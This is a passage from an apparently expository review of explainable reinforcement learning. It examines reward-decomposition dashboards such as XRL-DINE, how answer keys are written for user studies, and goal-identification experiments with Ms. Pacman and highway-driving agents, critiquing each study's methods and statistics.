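Suppose the same action is best for both satisfaction and revenue in 900 of 1,000 decisions, and the agent always takes it. In the other 100, the two goals conflict, and the agent chooses the better action for satisfaction 90 times. A developer who sees only the conflicts finds that the agent sacrifices revenue 90% of the time. Over all 1,000 decisions, however, it takes the best action for revenue 910 times. A developer who mistook the 90% for the overall rate might raise the weight on revenue unnecessarily.

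The Frogger study suggests that people generalise in this way, since those who saw only minima underestimated the best agent. It would help to show a random sample of ordinary decisions beside the conflicts, labelled as such. This would also make it possible to test whether people can recognise a decision without a serious conflict, which is impossible if they see only flagged decisions.

Selecting by conflict also misses some bugs. If the network badly underestimates how much a new server would improve both revenue and satisfaction, neither channel will favour adding one, so those two channels won't cause XRL-DINE to flag the decision. An engineer who knows the website might spot the mistake at once, so developers should be able to add any decision that surprises them, even if no rule flagged it.

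### Explaining an agent that has since changed

An online agent keeps learning, so the network a developer examines today differs slightly from the one that made yesterday's decision. Suppose that when the agent decided to do nothing, the totals were 11.0 for doing nothing and 10.7 for adding a server. By the time someone asks about the decision, the agent has learned that new servers help more than it had estimated, and the total for adding one has risen to 11.4. An explanation based on the new values would explain why the agent added a server, when in fact it did nothing.

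Developers therefore have to save the action values behind each decision when the agent makes it. The agent's replay memory, the store of past experience from which it learns, is not enough, because it holds states, actions and rewards but no action values. In XRL-DINE, the learning program passes the action values to the explanation program at every step. With three channels and five actions, there are 15 values per step, or 930,000 for the whole run of 62,000 steps, which fit into less than 8 megabytes. With the values saved, developers can change ρ later without running the agent again.

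The record should also show which actions were random exploration, because otherwise the sentence template could give a reason for an action that had none. Saved values aren't enough to answer every later question. To show what would have happened after another action, as COViz does, a developer needs a copy of the whole network from that time and a simulator that can return to the same state.

Saved copies also make it possible to ask what the latest round of learning changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how to show people such a change. Their agent moved through a grid, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants knew these scores. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its actions. The system then proposed whichever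 of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections, and they accepted or rejected it.

The researchers recruited 308 people, analysed the data of 280, and divided them into four groups. One group learned only that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side, one on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

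People who saw the board with the largest difference were best at choosing the policy that scored higher on average over 18 boards. Their advantage came mostly from harmful updates:

| | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful updates: chose the better policy over all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates: chose the better policy for the board they had corrected | 89.8% | 77.7% |

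The 42% is worse than chance. Many of these people had probably seen the new policy do better on the one board they were shown and accepted it, although it did worse elsewhere. They weren't aware of a problem. They rated the explanations about as highly overall as the other group did, and rated them higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

Choosing the most revealing board requires knowing how to score the policies. Solomon and colleagues had the true scores, but a developer who suspects that the reward function is wrong can't rely on it to find the worst changes. Their participants were not experts, and judged only whether the agent had improved, not whether it now gave more weight to lava or to blue balls. For SWIM, a developer could look for states in which the old and new networks choose different actions, and compare the channel values from both. If the new network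 adds a server where the old one lowered the dimmer, the developer could see whether the estimate for revenue, satisfaction or running costs had changed most.

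## Writing the questions and the answer key

After choosing a decision and an alternative, a developer needs a question, a list of possible answers and an answer key to test whether other people understand them. The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct, together with the rule that produced them. A badly chosen rule can make a thoughtful answer count as wrong, and people can answer some questions from what is on the screen without understanding the agent. Both risks arise in the user study in which Metzger and colleagues asked software engineers directly about sub-goals.

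### The engineers' tasks

The 54 participants played the role of a software engineer trying to understand an agent's decisions. They answered eight single-choice questions in three groups, using an interactive copy of the XRL-DINE dashboard that covered 21 time steps.

The first group of questions asked why the website was in a particular state. Participants had to distinguish the agent's actions from its adaptations. Every decision is an action, even No Adaptation, but only a decision that changes the website is an adaptation. Between steps 7 and 13, for example, the agent took seven actions and made no adaptations.

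Questions in the middle group were about why the agent made a decision at a given step, how certain it was, and what it might have done instead. Those in the final group were about the overall goal, the sub-goal the agent pursued, and the sub-goals of the alternatives.

Before the tasks, participants read a description of the website, a list of the agent's sub-goals, and a list of its actions with examples of their typical effects. They could reread this text at any time. They did not see the reward function, because its weights would have revealed how much each sub-goal counted. Metzger and colleagues wanted to know whether participants could work this out from the dashboard.

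Even with the formula withheld, someone who reads the names "user satisfaction", "revenue" and "running costs" may guess that a website puts its visitors first, which happens to match the weights. Researchers could prevent this by calling the sub-goals A, B and C. But engineers who debug a real system know what its sub-goals mean, so neutral names would make the test less realistic.

Participants then answered multiple-choice control questions to check whether they had understood the introduction. The questions covered the agent's goals, its actions and what each part of the dashboard displays. For the tasks, the survey software shuffled the possible answers for each participant, so that a habit of picking the first option would not favour any particular answer. It also timed each task from reading the question to submitting the answer, and participants knew when they were being timed. After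 each task, they reported which parts of the dashboard they had used.

Five researchers tried out the questionnaire beforehand, thinking aloud as they worked. Metzger and colleagues used their comments to make the wording less ambiguous.

### What the engineers got right

Participants answered 76% of the tasks correctly on average, whereas random guessing would have produced 21%.

| Task | Subject | Correct | Average time (min:s) |
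| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | state of the website | 65% | 2:00 |
| 2 | state of the website | 91% | 0:56 |
| 3 | decision and alternatives | 94% | 0:47 |
| 4 | decision and alternatives | 61% | 1:59 |
| 5 | decision and alternatives | 63% | 1:30 |
| 6 | goals | 80% | 1:05 |
| 7 | goals | 69% | 0:46 |
| 8 | goals | 83% | 1:16 |

Metzger and colleagues report averages of 80%, 72% and 77% for the three groups. Tasks 6 to 8 are the only run of tasks at the end of the list that averages 77%, so they are almost certainly the questions about goals. The boundary between the other two groups is a little less certain, because the division in the table gives averages of 78% and 73% instead of the reported 80% and 72%.

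If the last three tasks follow the order in which Metzger and colleagues describe them, 80% of participants identified the overall goal, 69% the sub-goal the agent pursued, and 83% the sub-goals of the alternatives. Participants answered task 7 faster than any other, yet 17 of the 54 got it wrong. They spent much longer on tasks 4 and 5, which suggests they knew those were hard. Task 7 may have looked easy because the tallest segment of a chart seemed to give the answer. It may also have had more than one defensible answer, as the question about the agent's decision at step 13 would.

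The low scores on tasks 4 and 5 may be partly due to the dashboard's terminology. An engineer could understand the agent and still misread the "Uncertain Action" flag by taking it to mean that the total values of two actions were close.

A third of participants got all eight tasks right. If success on each task had been independent of success on the others, only about 10% would have. Some people had evidently learned to use the dashboard well and others had not, so the average describes neither group. The study found no significant differences by degree or job.

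Only 22 participants answered every control question correctly. They got 82% of the tasks right, which implies about 71% for the other 32. That gap is small, given that the other 32 had misunderstood or forgotten something about the goals, the actions or the dashboard. Either their mistakes were minor, or they could solve most tasks without knowing what the control questions tested.

The comparison with guessing is also less informative than it looks. The 21% figure is an average over eight tasks, but the chance of guessing right depends on the number of options and is 33% when a question offers only the three sub-goals. Anyone who has read the introduction also doesn't have to guess at random.

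Metzger and colleagues excluded another 23 people who began the questionnaire but didn't finish it. If people who struggled with the dashboard were more likely to give up, 76% is too high an estimate for everyone who tried it. Most of those who finished were students or researchers, and only 11% worked in industry.

The tasks took just over ten minutes in total. Metzger and colleagues define efficiency as correct tasks per minute and report an average of 0.67. At that rate, each correct task takes about a minute and a half, but they interpret the figure as two-thirds of a minute per correct task.

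Participants also rated the dashboard's usefulness (64% of ratings were positive and 15% negative) and its ease of use (53% and 28%). The statement that it would make their job easier got the most positive ratings, 72%, although few participants had a job in industry. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns against relying on such ratings, because an explanation that people believe is useful may not be useful or accurate. Metzger and colleagues went further than much of the field by also measuring performance, since only 12 of the 49 papers in the survey included user studies.

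### Whether a control group would be unfair

Because every participant in the 2023 study had the dashboard, nobody can say how much of the 76% it was responsible for.

Metzger and colleagues anticipated this objection. They considered a comparison unfair because they expected that engineers without XRL-DINE could only guess, writing that "we would only measure the degree of unfairness".

The reply relies on an assumption that a control group would test. If engineers without the dashboard had scored 21%, the assumption would have been right and the case for XRL-DINE much stronger. If they had scored 60%, the dashboard would have added 16 percentage points, and most of the correct answers would not have depended on it.

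Explanation studies often include a group without explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people, compared several kinds of explanation with a baseline that had none. The fairness objection is stronger if the control group gets no information. In a better comparison for XRL-DINE, the control group would get the same record of states, actions and rewards without the channel values. Researchers could also give a third group only the total value of each action. Comparing that group with the one using the full dashboard would show what splitting the values by sub-goal adds. Metzger and colleagues suggest comparing the parts of XRL-DINE with one another, or the whole with the two older methods it combines.

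For the journal version, Metzger and colleagues (2024) decided to use a control group after all, splitting 73 software engineers into one group with access to XRL-DINE and one without. They also measured how confident participants were in their answers and how they used the dashboard. The abstract lists these measures but gives no scores for either group, so the 76% from the preprint should not be read as the effect of the dashboard.

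The most relevant comparison is between the two groups' scores on the questions about goals for each task. An overall average could hide that the dashboard helped a lot with questions about the agent's certainty but hardly at all with sub-goals that people could guess. However, the difference on a single task must be large to rule out chance. If the 73 engineers were split evenly, and 77% of one group and 60% of the other answered a question correctly, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance.

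The new total is 19 more than the original 54. If the researchers had kept the original participants as the treatment group and recruited the control group later, differences in recruitment could affect the comparison. Random assignment from a single pool would avoid this.

Measuring confidence helps separate unsure wrong answers from confident ones. An engineer who names the wrong sub-goal but is unsure will probably check before changing the reward function, while one who is certain may introduce a new bug. Dashboards can make confident wrong answers more common even as they raise the average score, so a study should report confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

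### What a correct answer shows

Even with a control group, the correct answers would have to be ones the dashboard displays, because participants had to solve the tasks with it. For a flagged decision, the dashboard's one-sentence explanation includes the sub-goals, so participants could copy an answer from it.

Suppose a programming error had swapped the labels "revenue" and "running costs" throughout the dashboard. Anyone who wrote the answer key from the dashboard would have swapped them too. Participants who read the charts correctly would still have scored well, even though their answers about those two sub-goals would have been false. A control group would not have revealed the error, because it would have done badly on the same key. It might even have done worse than usual, since people relying on common sense would have given the true answers and been marked wrong.

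A high score therefore shows that people can read the dashboard. That is worth knowing, because an explanation that nobody can read is useless, and the 61% on task 4 shows that reading it isn't trivial. But claiming that participants understood the agent also requires evidence that the displayed values are right and that people can do more with them than repeat them.

The key can also be arbitrary when the values are right. In the earlier example where the agent did nothing instead of adding a server, several reasonable rules give different answers about which sub-goal each action served:

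| Rule behind the key | Doing nothing (chosen) | Adding a server (rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel with the largest value | satisfaction | satisfaction |
| Channel furthest above its own lowest value | satisfaction | satisfaction |
| Channel with the largest gain over the other action | costs | revenue |
| Channel that ranks this action highest | satisfaction | revenue |

An engineer who compares the two actions directly would answer "costs" and "revenue". That engineer would score zero out of two under either of the top two rules, while someone who looked only for the tallest segment would get both right. When a third of participants miss a question about sub-goals, as on task 7, the researchers should check which answers those participants gave before concluding that they didn't understand. If most of the wrong answers agree with another sensible rule, the question is probably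 at fault.

### Questions with one right answer

Naming the action to compare against removes most of this ambiguity. The question "Which sub-goal did the agent pursue when it did nothing?" has at least two good answers, but "Compared with adding a server, for which sub-goal did the agent expect the biggest gain from doing nothing?" has only one, running costs. The matching question about the rejected action is "Compared with doing nothing, for which sub-goals did the agent expect adding a server to do better?", and the only answer is revenue.

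The second question needs the plural because an alternative may do better for two sub-goals or for none. A single-choice format can record this only if the options include combinations. Three sub-goals give eight combinations, including none, so it is simpler to let people tick as many as apply.

A question about the overall goal is harder to repair, because "overall goal" could mean the sub-goal with the largest weight, the one that contributed most over the 21 steps, or the whole weighted sum, and these can differ. A question about a trade-off has a clearer answer, such as whether the agent would accept a stated slowdown in responses in return for a stated increase in revenue. To answer it, people need some idea of how strongly the agent favours each sub-goal, which a developer has to know before changing the weights.

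Participants also need a "cannot tell" option. Without one, people who don't know must guess, and some of their guesses will be correct. The option only works if it is sometimes the right answer. It is right, for example, when the agent took a random exploratory action, which served no sub-goal, or when two channels' contributions to a decision differ by less than the likely error of the estimates.

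Scoring can further discourage guessing. Suppose a question offers "cannot tell" and three sub-goals, one of which is correct. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses half a point and "cannot tell" earns nothing, someone who picks a sub-goal at random gains 1/3 · 1 − 2/3 · 1/2 = 0 points on average. Participants should know the rule in advance, since otherwise cautious people will choose "cannot tell" more often than confident people with the same knowledge. When "cannot tell" is the correct answer, it should earn the full point.

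### Decisions that participants have not seen explained

Researchers can hide the explanation for the decision they ask about, so that participants have to use their understanding of the agent instead of reading the answer off a chart. Participants might study the dashboard for several stretches of traffic, then see only the state of the website at a new moment and say what the agent will do and which sub-goals favour that action. Alabdulkarim and colleagues used new situations in this way to test people's predictions.

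New decisions need to be chosen carefully, because people can predict some of them correctly without understanding the agent. Someone who always predicted that the agent would repeat its previous action would be right on six of the eight steps from step 7 to step 14. The exceptions are step 7, when the agent stopped lowering the dimmer, and step 14, when it added a server. A test with more decisions like these two would show whether people knew what made the agent change its behaviour.

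EARL, a software library built by Gajcin and colleagues, can help to find such moments. It generates counterfactual states, which are situations similar to a real one except that the agent would have acted differently. They tried four methods on their bike-sharing agent, using 100 states in which the best and worst actions had very different values. Each pair of states could become a test question. Participants would study the agent's real decision, then say whether it would act differently in the altered situation. Running the agent on both states provides the answer key.

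Test writers would first have to check that these states are possible. Gajcin and colleagues checked, for example, that no station held more bikes than it had room for. All the states from three of the methods passed such checks, but only 82% of those from the fourth did. Once trained, the fourth method produced a state in under a millisecond, whereas the others took between about 35 and 191 seconds. Even three minutes per item is acceptable for a questionnaire with a few dozen items, so there is little reason to use the faster method and risk impossible states.

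Gajcin and colleagues evaluated these methods by computer, without testing them on people. They measured whether an altered state is possible and how similar it is to the original, but a possible state can still confuse a reader.

### A key from a separate calculation

Hiding the explanation does not help if the values behind it are wrong, but the researcher can check those values in a simulator. The researcher starts from the same state, takes one action, lets the agent follow its usual policy, and adds up the satisfaction, revenue and costs that follow, discounting later rewards as the agent does. Repeating this for a rejected action gives the difference between the two actions for each sub-goal. The calculation does not use the network's estimates of channel values, although the network still chooses the later actions.

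*CrystalBox* (2023) describes a system that predicts future reward separately for each component, and reports a similar test. The researchers measured the system's prediction error for both the actions the policy took and those it did not take. In two test environments, the predictions were more accurate than those of two sampling methods for all three reward components. Testing the untaken actions is important here because questions about rejected alternatives depend on those predictions.

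Detecting a small difference takes many simulated runs. Suppose the total for satisfaction varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2, and the researcher wants to detect a true difference of 0.2 between two actions. Making that difference twice its standard error takes about 800 independent runs of each action. Using the same recorded traffic for both actions would usually reduce the number of runs needed. If the answer still isn't clear after a reasonable number of runs, the question is a poor one for a test, or "cannot tell" should be the correct answer.

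The answer key for a test about the agent's reasons should still come from the agent's own estimates, since the agent used those to choose. The researcher can then use the simulation to find decisions where the estimates are unreliable, and either drop those decisions or use them for a separate question about whether the agent was mistaken.

### Answers from a language model

Metzger and colleagues point out that people like to ask for explanations in conversation, which the dashboard doesn't allow. Metzger, Bartel and Laufer therefore built Chat4XAI, a chatbot that answers questions about a reinforcement learning agent in ordinary language. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023) describes how they built it with OpenAI's ChatGPT and carefully designed prompts. Older dialogue systems needed a list of questions and answers in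 advance, but a language model can respond to questions its developers did not foresee. The chatbot is for users of service-oriented systems as well as developers, according to *Chat4XAI Explains Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions* (2023), a page from paluno, the researchers' institute.

The researchers evaluated the fidelity and stability of the chatbot's explanations on an example of an adaptive service. Fidelity usually means how well an explanation matches the model it explains, and stability means how little the explanation changes when someone asks the same question again. The abstract contains no figures for either. Even if it did, results for ChatGPT in 2023 would be a poor guide to a chatbot built on a current model.

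Stable answers are easy to mistake for accurate ones. A chatbot that answered "user satisfaction" to every question about sub-goals would be perfectly stable, and on an agent like SWIM's it would often be right. Unstable answers do limit accuracy, however. If a chatbot answers the same single-choice question with "costs" seven times out of ten and "revenue" three times, at most seven of those answers can be correct. A useful test would also vary the wording of the question and the order of the options, since a developer won't use the researchers' exact phrasing.

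Fidelity has the same problem as the engineers' answer key. If the chatbot's prompt contains the channel values and the evaluation checks its answers against them, a high score shows only that the chatbot can read numbers and put them into words. If the labels were swapped, the chatbot would repeat the error, as the dashboard did.

*TalkToAgent*, a later system, uses language models to choose the kind of explanation a question calls for and to write the code that produces it. On a simulated system of four connected water tanks, it matched questions to explanation tasks with high accuracy, but that accuracy doesn't measure how often the final answer was true. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) addresses that problem by converting a language model's explanations into explicit rules. A rule such as "when traffic is high and the dimmer is at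 0, the agent adds a server" is easier to check against the agent's decisions than a loose paragraph. Such a rule describes what the agent does, though, so it could predict every action correctly and still name the wrong sub-goal as the reason.

A language model could also help to test a questionnaire before any engineer sees it. Its answers would show roughly how many questions can be answered from background knowledge when it has only the introduction and the questions, and how many require only reading the dashboard's values when it has those too. Questions it answers correctly in either condition may still help check that people can operate the dashboard, but correct answers to them are weak evidence that anyone understands the agent.

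## Testing people on agents whose goals are known

An answer key taken from an explanation tool contains the tool's mistakes. Researchers can get an independent key by choosing the agents' goals themselves. They train several agents in one environment, each on a different reward function. Then they show people an explanation of one agent's decision and ask which of the listed goals that agent has. In this test, called goal identification, an answer is correct if it matches the reward function used in training. A mislabelled explanation would then lead to low scores instead of going unnoticed.

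### The case for scoring answers

Many studies ask participants how well they understood an explanation or how satisfied they were with it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings measure people's opinions, not whether the explanation helps with a given task. Ratings may also depend on who the participants are and how researchers phrase the questions, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers would still use ratings to learn what people prefer, but they want researchers to test whether an explanation works by measuring what people can do with it.

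They compare several tests that suit debugging:

| Test | What people have to work out | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next action | what the agent will do next | can be easy to guess, and reveals little about aims when a task takes hundreds of actions |
| Goal | which of several goals the agent has overall | researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions | nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
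| Counterfactual policy | what change in the situation would make the agent act differently | finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |

Each test also limits what the explanation may contain, because an explanation that states the answer makes the test pointless.

Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goal, so they suggest that researchers might have to label situations by hand. They use "sub-goal" to mean a stage on the way to a goal, such as a soldier crossing the nearest bridge to protect a villager. The SWIM agent's sub-goals are instead aims that it balances at every step, so a researcher can calculate the answer from the channel values once the question specifies which two actions to compare.

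### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues tried goal identification with 100 people and the video game Ms. Pacman. The player moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them too. The researchers trained one agent for each of four goals:

| Goal | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
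| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

Human players might well have any of the first three goals. Towers and colleagues added the fourth to see whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to them, as developers often must when looking for bugs.

Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose one of the four goals. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

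One type of explanation was a video. The program searched the agent's training for a moment that resembled the current one, then showed what the agent did from there.

Another was a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 time steps, shown as a chart with a short written description. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, describes how to compute it with a network that splits the action value into a separate reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything after that. The network learns these numbers by comparing successive forecasts. For example, its forecast of the reward four steps ahead should match, after discounting, the forecast for three steps ahead that it makes one step later.

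Developers can also compare the forecasts for two actions. In Seaquest, another video game, Towers compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came earlier with firing, and after that the two forecasts were the same. The agent would probably have fired a moment later anyway.

The remaining two types dealt only with the agent's next action. One described that action in a sentence, and the other was a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the action.

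| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got at least three right. The video was the only explanation that clearly beat guessing for every goal.

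The two forward-looking explanations did best, which makes sense, since a single action rarely reveals a long-term goal. But the video also had the advantage of letting people watch the agent play, which has little to do with explaining decisions. Towers and colleagues had no group that watched ordinary clips of the game, so we can't tell whether choosing a similar situation helped. The video also leaves out the agent's value estimates, so it could help someone recognise that an agent hunts ghosts without showing what the agent expected from the actions it rejected.

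### Where the wrong answers came from

With the videos, people mostly confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, more people chose energy pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41). When its goal was to lose a life, 45 answered correctly, but 28 chose energy pills and ghosts and 21 chose survival. An agent running towards a ghost to die probably looks much like one hunting it. Adding a server on SWIM is similarly ambiguous, because it shortens waiting times and also makes room for more optional content.

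The forecasts had a different problem, because they included negative rewards only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life. People could therefore identify that agent from the sign of the numbers, and did so about half the time. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time.

Even the 50% is disappointing. Someone who knew that negative numbers meant "lose a life" and guessed among the other three goals would have scored 50% overall, well above the actual 34.9%. The forecasts also held clues to the other goals, since an agent that earns 0.5 at every step should have a nearly flat forecast. Many participants evidently couldn't connect the chart with a reward function. Developers might find this much easier because they write reward functions.

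Descriptions of the next action led people to choose the goals that seemed most natural. Each goal was correct equally often, but people answered "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots, but say this needs more research. Such a preference can make an explanation look effective for one goal. People identified the survival agent 46.5% of the time, but they would have identified it 36% of the time by choosing "survive" just as often without looking at the explanation.

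With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent whose goal was to lose a life, for example, it was "eat dots". Towers and colleagues point out that saliency maps can identify a goal only if the network relies on the parts of the screen that people think matter for that goal. A highlighted ghost could mean that the agent is chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to be caught.

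### Confidence and accuracy

After each question, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The next table combines the "confident" and "very confident" answers.

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct among those answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% |

People were confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, yet those answers were no better than guesses. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with confidence only for the videos, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right, but five answers are too few to mean much. With the next-action descriptions, only 21% of the "very confident" answers were right, but there were just 48 of them, so the difference from 25%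 could easily be chance.

The overall ratings were just as misleading. Participants gave the next-action descriptions 3.50 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent's goal, almost as high as the 3.56 they gave the videos. They gave the forecasts the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, even though forecasts led to the second-highest accuracy.

Towers and colleagues call this overconfidence, which seems fair for people who were "very confident" and mostly wrong. But the scale doesn't measure how overconfident they were, because "confident" doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. Someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of being right might reasonably call themselves confident when random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Researchers could instead ask for a percentage. If people say 80% and are right 30% of the time, they are overconfident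 by 50 percentage points.

Confidence can also rise without accuracy in other kinds of decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered difficult questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence increased, but the explanations did not make them more accurate.

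Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses of their own study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. With only four questions per explanation, one slip matters, so a repeat of the study might ask five or six, or show each person fewer types of explanation. Participants answered comprehension questions at the start, but there were no later attention checks.

Videos showed that the agents sometimes took actions that were bad for their own goal, at least in a human's view. A participant who reasons correctly from such an action may reach the wrong answer. Longer training might reduce these mistakes, but it would be useful to know how often they occurred in the 20 moments that participants saw. An agent can also get a high score in training without clearly pursuing one goal at each of those moments.

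### Asking which reward matters more

A goal identification test with four separate goals does not show whether people can recognise a compromise. Septon and colleagues therefore asked which of two rewards an agent put first. Participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would give about 33%. (Towers and colleagues describe this as a test in which people chose the better of two agents, but Septon and colleagues asked about each agent's own priorities.)

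One of their two environments was a simulated highway with four agents. All lost 3 points for a crash, but they earned different rewards for three kinds of driving:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Using the right-hand lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The other environment was Pacman, with agents that prioritized normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts. After exclusions, Septon and colleagues had data from 127 people for the highway environment and 159 for Pacman.

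Each environment had four groups of participants. Two groups saw moments that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had selected because the gaps between their action values were large, and the other two saw random moments. In each pair, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with charts of the agent's reward channels.

The charts improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped people without charts in Pacman, but not on the highway. Adding it to the charts made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when two rewards were close. For Fast and Furious, which earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rates were:

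| | With charts | Without charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 55% | 26% |
| Random moments | 44% | 18% |

People without charts did worse than guessing. Perhaps they saw a fast car weaving through traffic and thought changing lanes was itself a goal. Channel values should prevent this kind of mistake because they separate a goal from an action that merely serves it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because adding charts also meant replacing videos with still images. The charts might have helped even more beside a video, or the videos might have distracted people. Septon and colleagues also suggest that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. The charts show how much each reward contributes, and participants had to say which reward mattered more, so many could have read the answer off the chart.

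Knowing an agent's reward function is not always enough to determine the correct answers. The Pacman agent with equal weights on all its rewards preferred normal pills, although each one earned less than a power pill or a ghost, because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore determined the Pacman agents' priorities by watching their actions and action values over several games. This is sensible, but it makes the answer key less independent of the charts, and that independence is what makes goal identification attractive. If the action values were wrong, the charts and the key could both contain the same error.

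On the highway, the answer key seems to be based on the size of the rewards. An agent can keep collecting the reward for the right-hand lane by staying there, but has to move again to earn another reward for changing lanes. An agent that gets 8 for changing lanes and 5 for being in the right-hand lane therefore might not spend most of its effort on changing lanes. A question about what the agent "cares about more" should state whether the phrase refers to the reward for one event or the total reward the agent expects.

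### Showing the outcomes of rejected actions

Amitai and colleagues used the first three reward functions from the highway table to test COViz, the tool that shows what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. They asked participants, for example, whether an agent put more weight on high speed or on changing lanes.

The first study recruited 147 people and analysed the answers of 115. Each person received one type of explanation. The second study recruited 50 people and analysed the answers of 49. Everyone used three types of explanation, each with a different agent.

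| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| Outcomes of rejected actions | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Outcomes and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either of its parts. There was no significant difference between the parts.

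Amitai and colleagues do not state how often a random guess would be right. With only two possible answers, it would be right 50% of the time, and people shown only COViz or only reward decomposition would have done worse than that. The researchers describe both groups as better than random, so they probably allowed a third answer such as "indifferent", as Septon and colleagues did. Without the success rate for guessing, we can tell that combining the two methods helped, but not how well people understood the agents.

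The combination may also have helped for a reason other than its videos. Amitai and colleagues write that the reward decomposition group's chart showed the chosen action's values, while the combined group's chart also showed the rejected action's values. If that is what people saw, only the combined group could subtract one action's values from the other's. Researchers could test whether the videos mattered by adding a group that saw charts for both actions and no video.

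That comparison would be especially useful for questions about sub-goals. A video of the SWIM website after a server is added would show shorter waiting times and perhaps more recommendations. A chart would show how much the agent expected to gain from each of these changes. If the agent expected almost no extra revenue but the simulated outcome shows plenty, the developer has found a possible fault in the agent's estimates.

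The combination helped participants most in the second study, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last, and 28 ranked COViz alone first. One participant found the combination too confusing. Everyone saw it last, which could have affected both their rankings and their scores, but the first study, which did not have this problem, found the same advantage for the combination.

Confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the types of explanation in either study. In the first study, the group that saw only videos of the agent had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, but the lowest accuracy. Amitai and colleagues would have had no reason to recommend the combination based on the ratings alone.

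### Asking which objects matter

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes another test with Pacman agents. The researchers trained one agent on the game's usual scoring, which makes blue ghosts valuable, another to eat power pills, and a third to avoid dying. For each agent, people saw five moments in the game and the agent's actions, then selected up to two objects as most important to its strategy. They chose from Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries.

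People earned a point if they picked the right object and no others, though they could also pick Pacman because it mattered to all three agents. Picking one or two objects at random would earn a point about a tenth of the time.

The explanations were altered pictures of the game. Starting from a real moment, a neural network changed the picture with the aim of making the agent choose another action while altering as little as possible. People moved a slider to watch the real picture turn into the altered one. Average scores out of three, for 81 people, were:

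| Explanation | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 |
| Altered pictures from an older method | 1.18 |
| Altered pictures from the new method | 1.65 |

The new method was significantly better than both other conditions, which is encouraging given that only 46% to 59% of its pictures made the Pacman agents take the intended action. Some people also complained that the pictures contained visual errors.

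Better scores did not help people choose an agent for a job. When asked which agent should play to score more points or survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. Choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. An agent that survives longer does not necessarily score more, because a more aggressive one can earn many points from blue ghosts. Similarly, a developer who correctly identifies a SWIM agent's priority could still misjudge how much revenue it will bring in.

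The people who saw altered pictures weren't more satisfied either. People given no explanations gave an average satisfaction rating of about 3.8 out of 5. Users of the older method gave about 3.2, although they scored higher on average than the people given no explanations.

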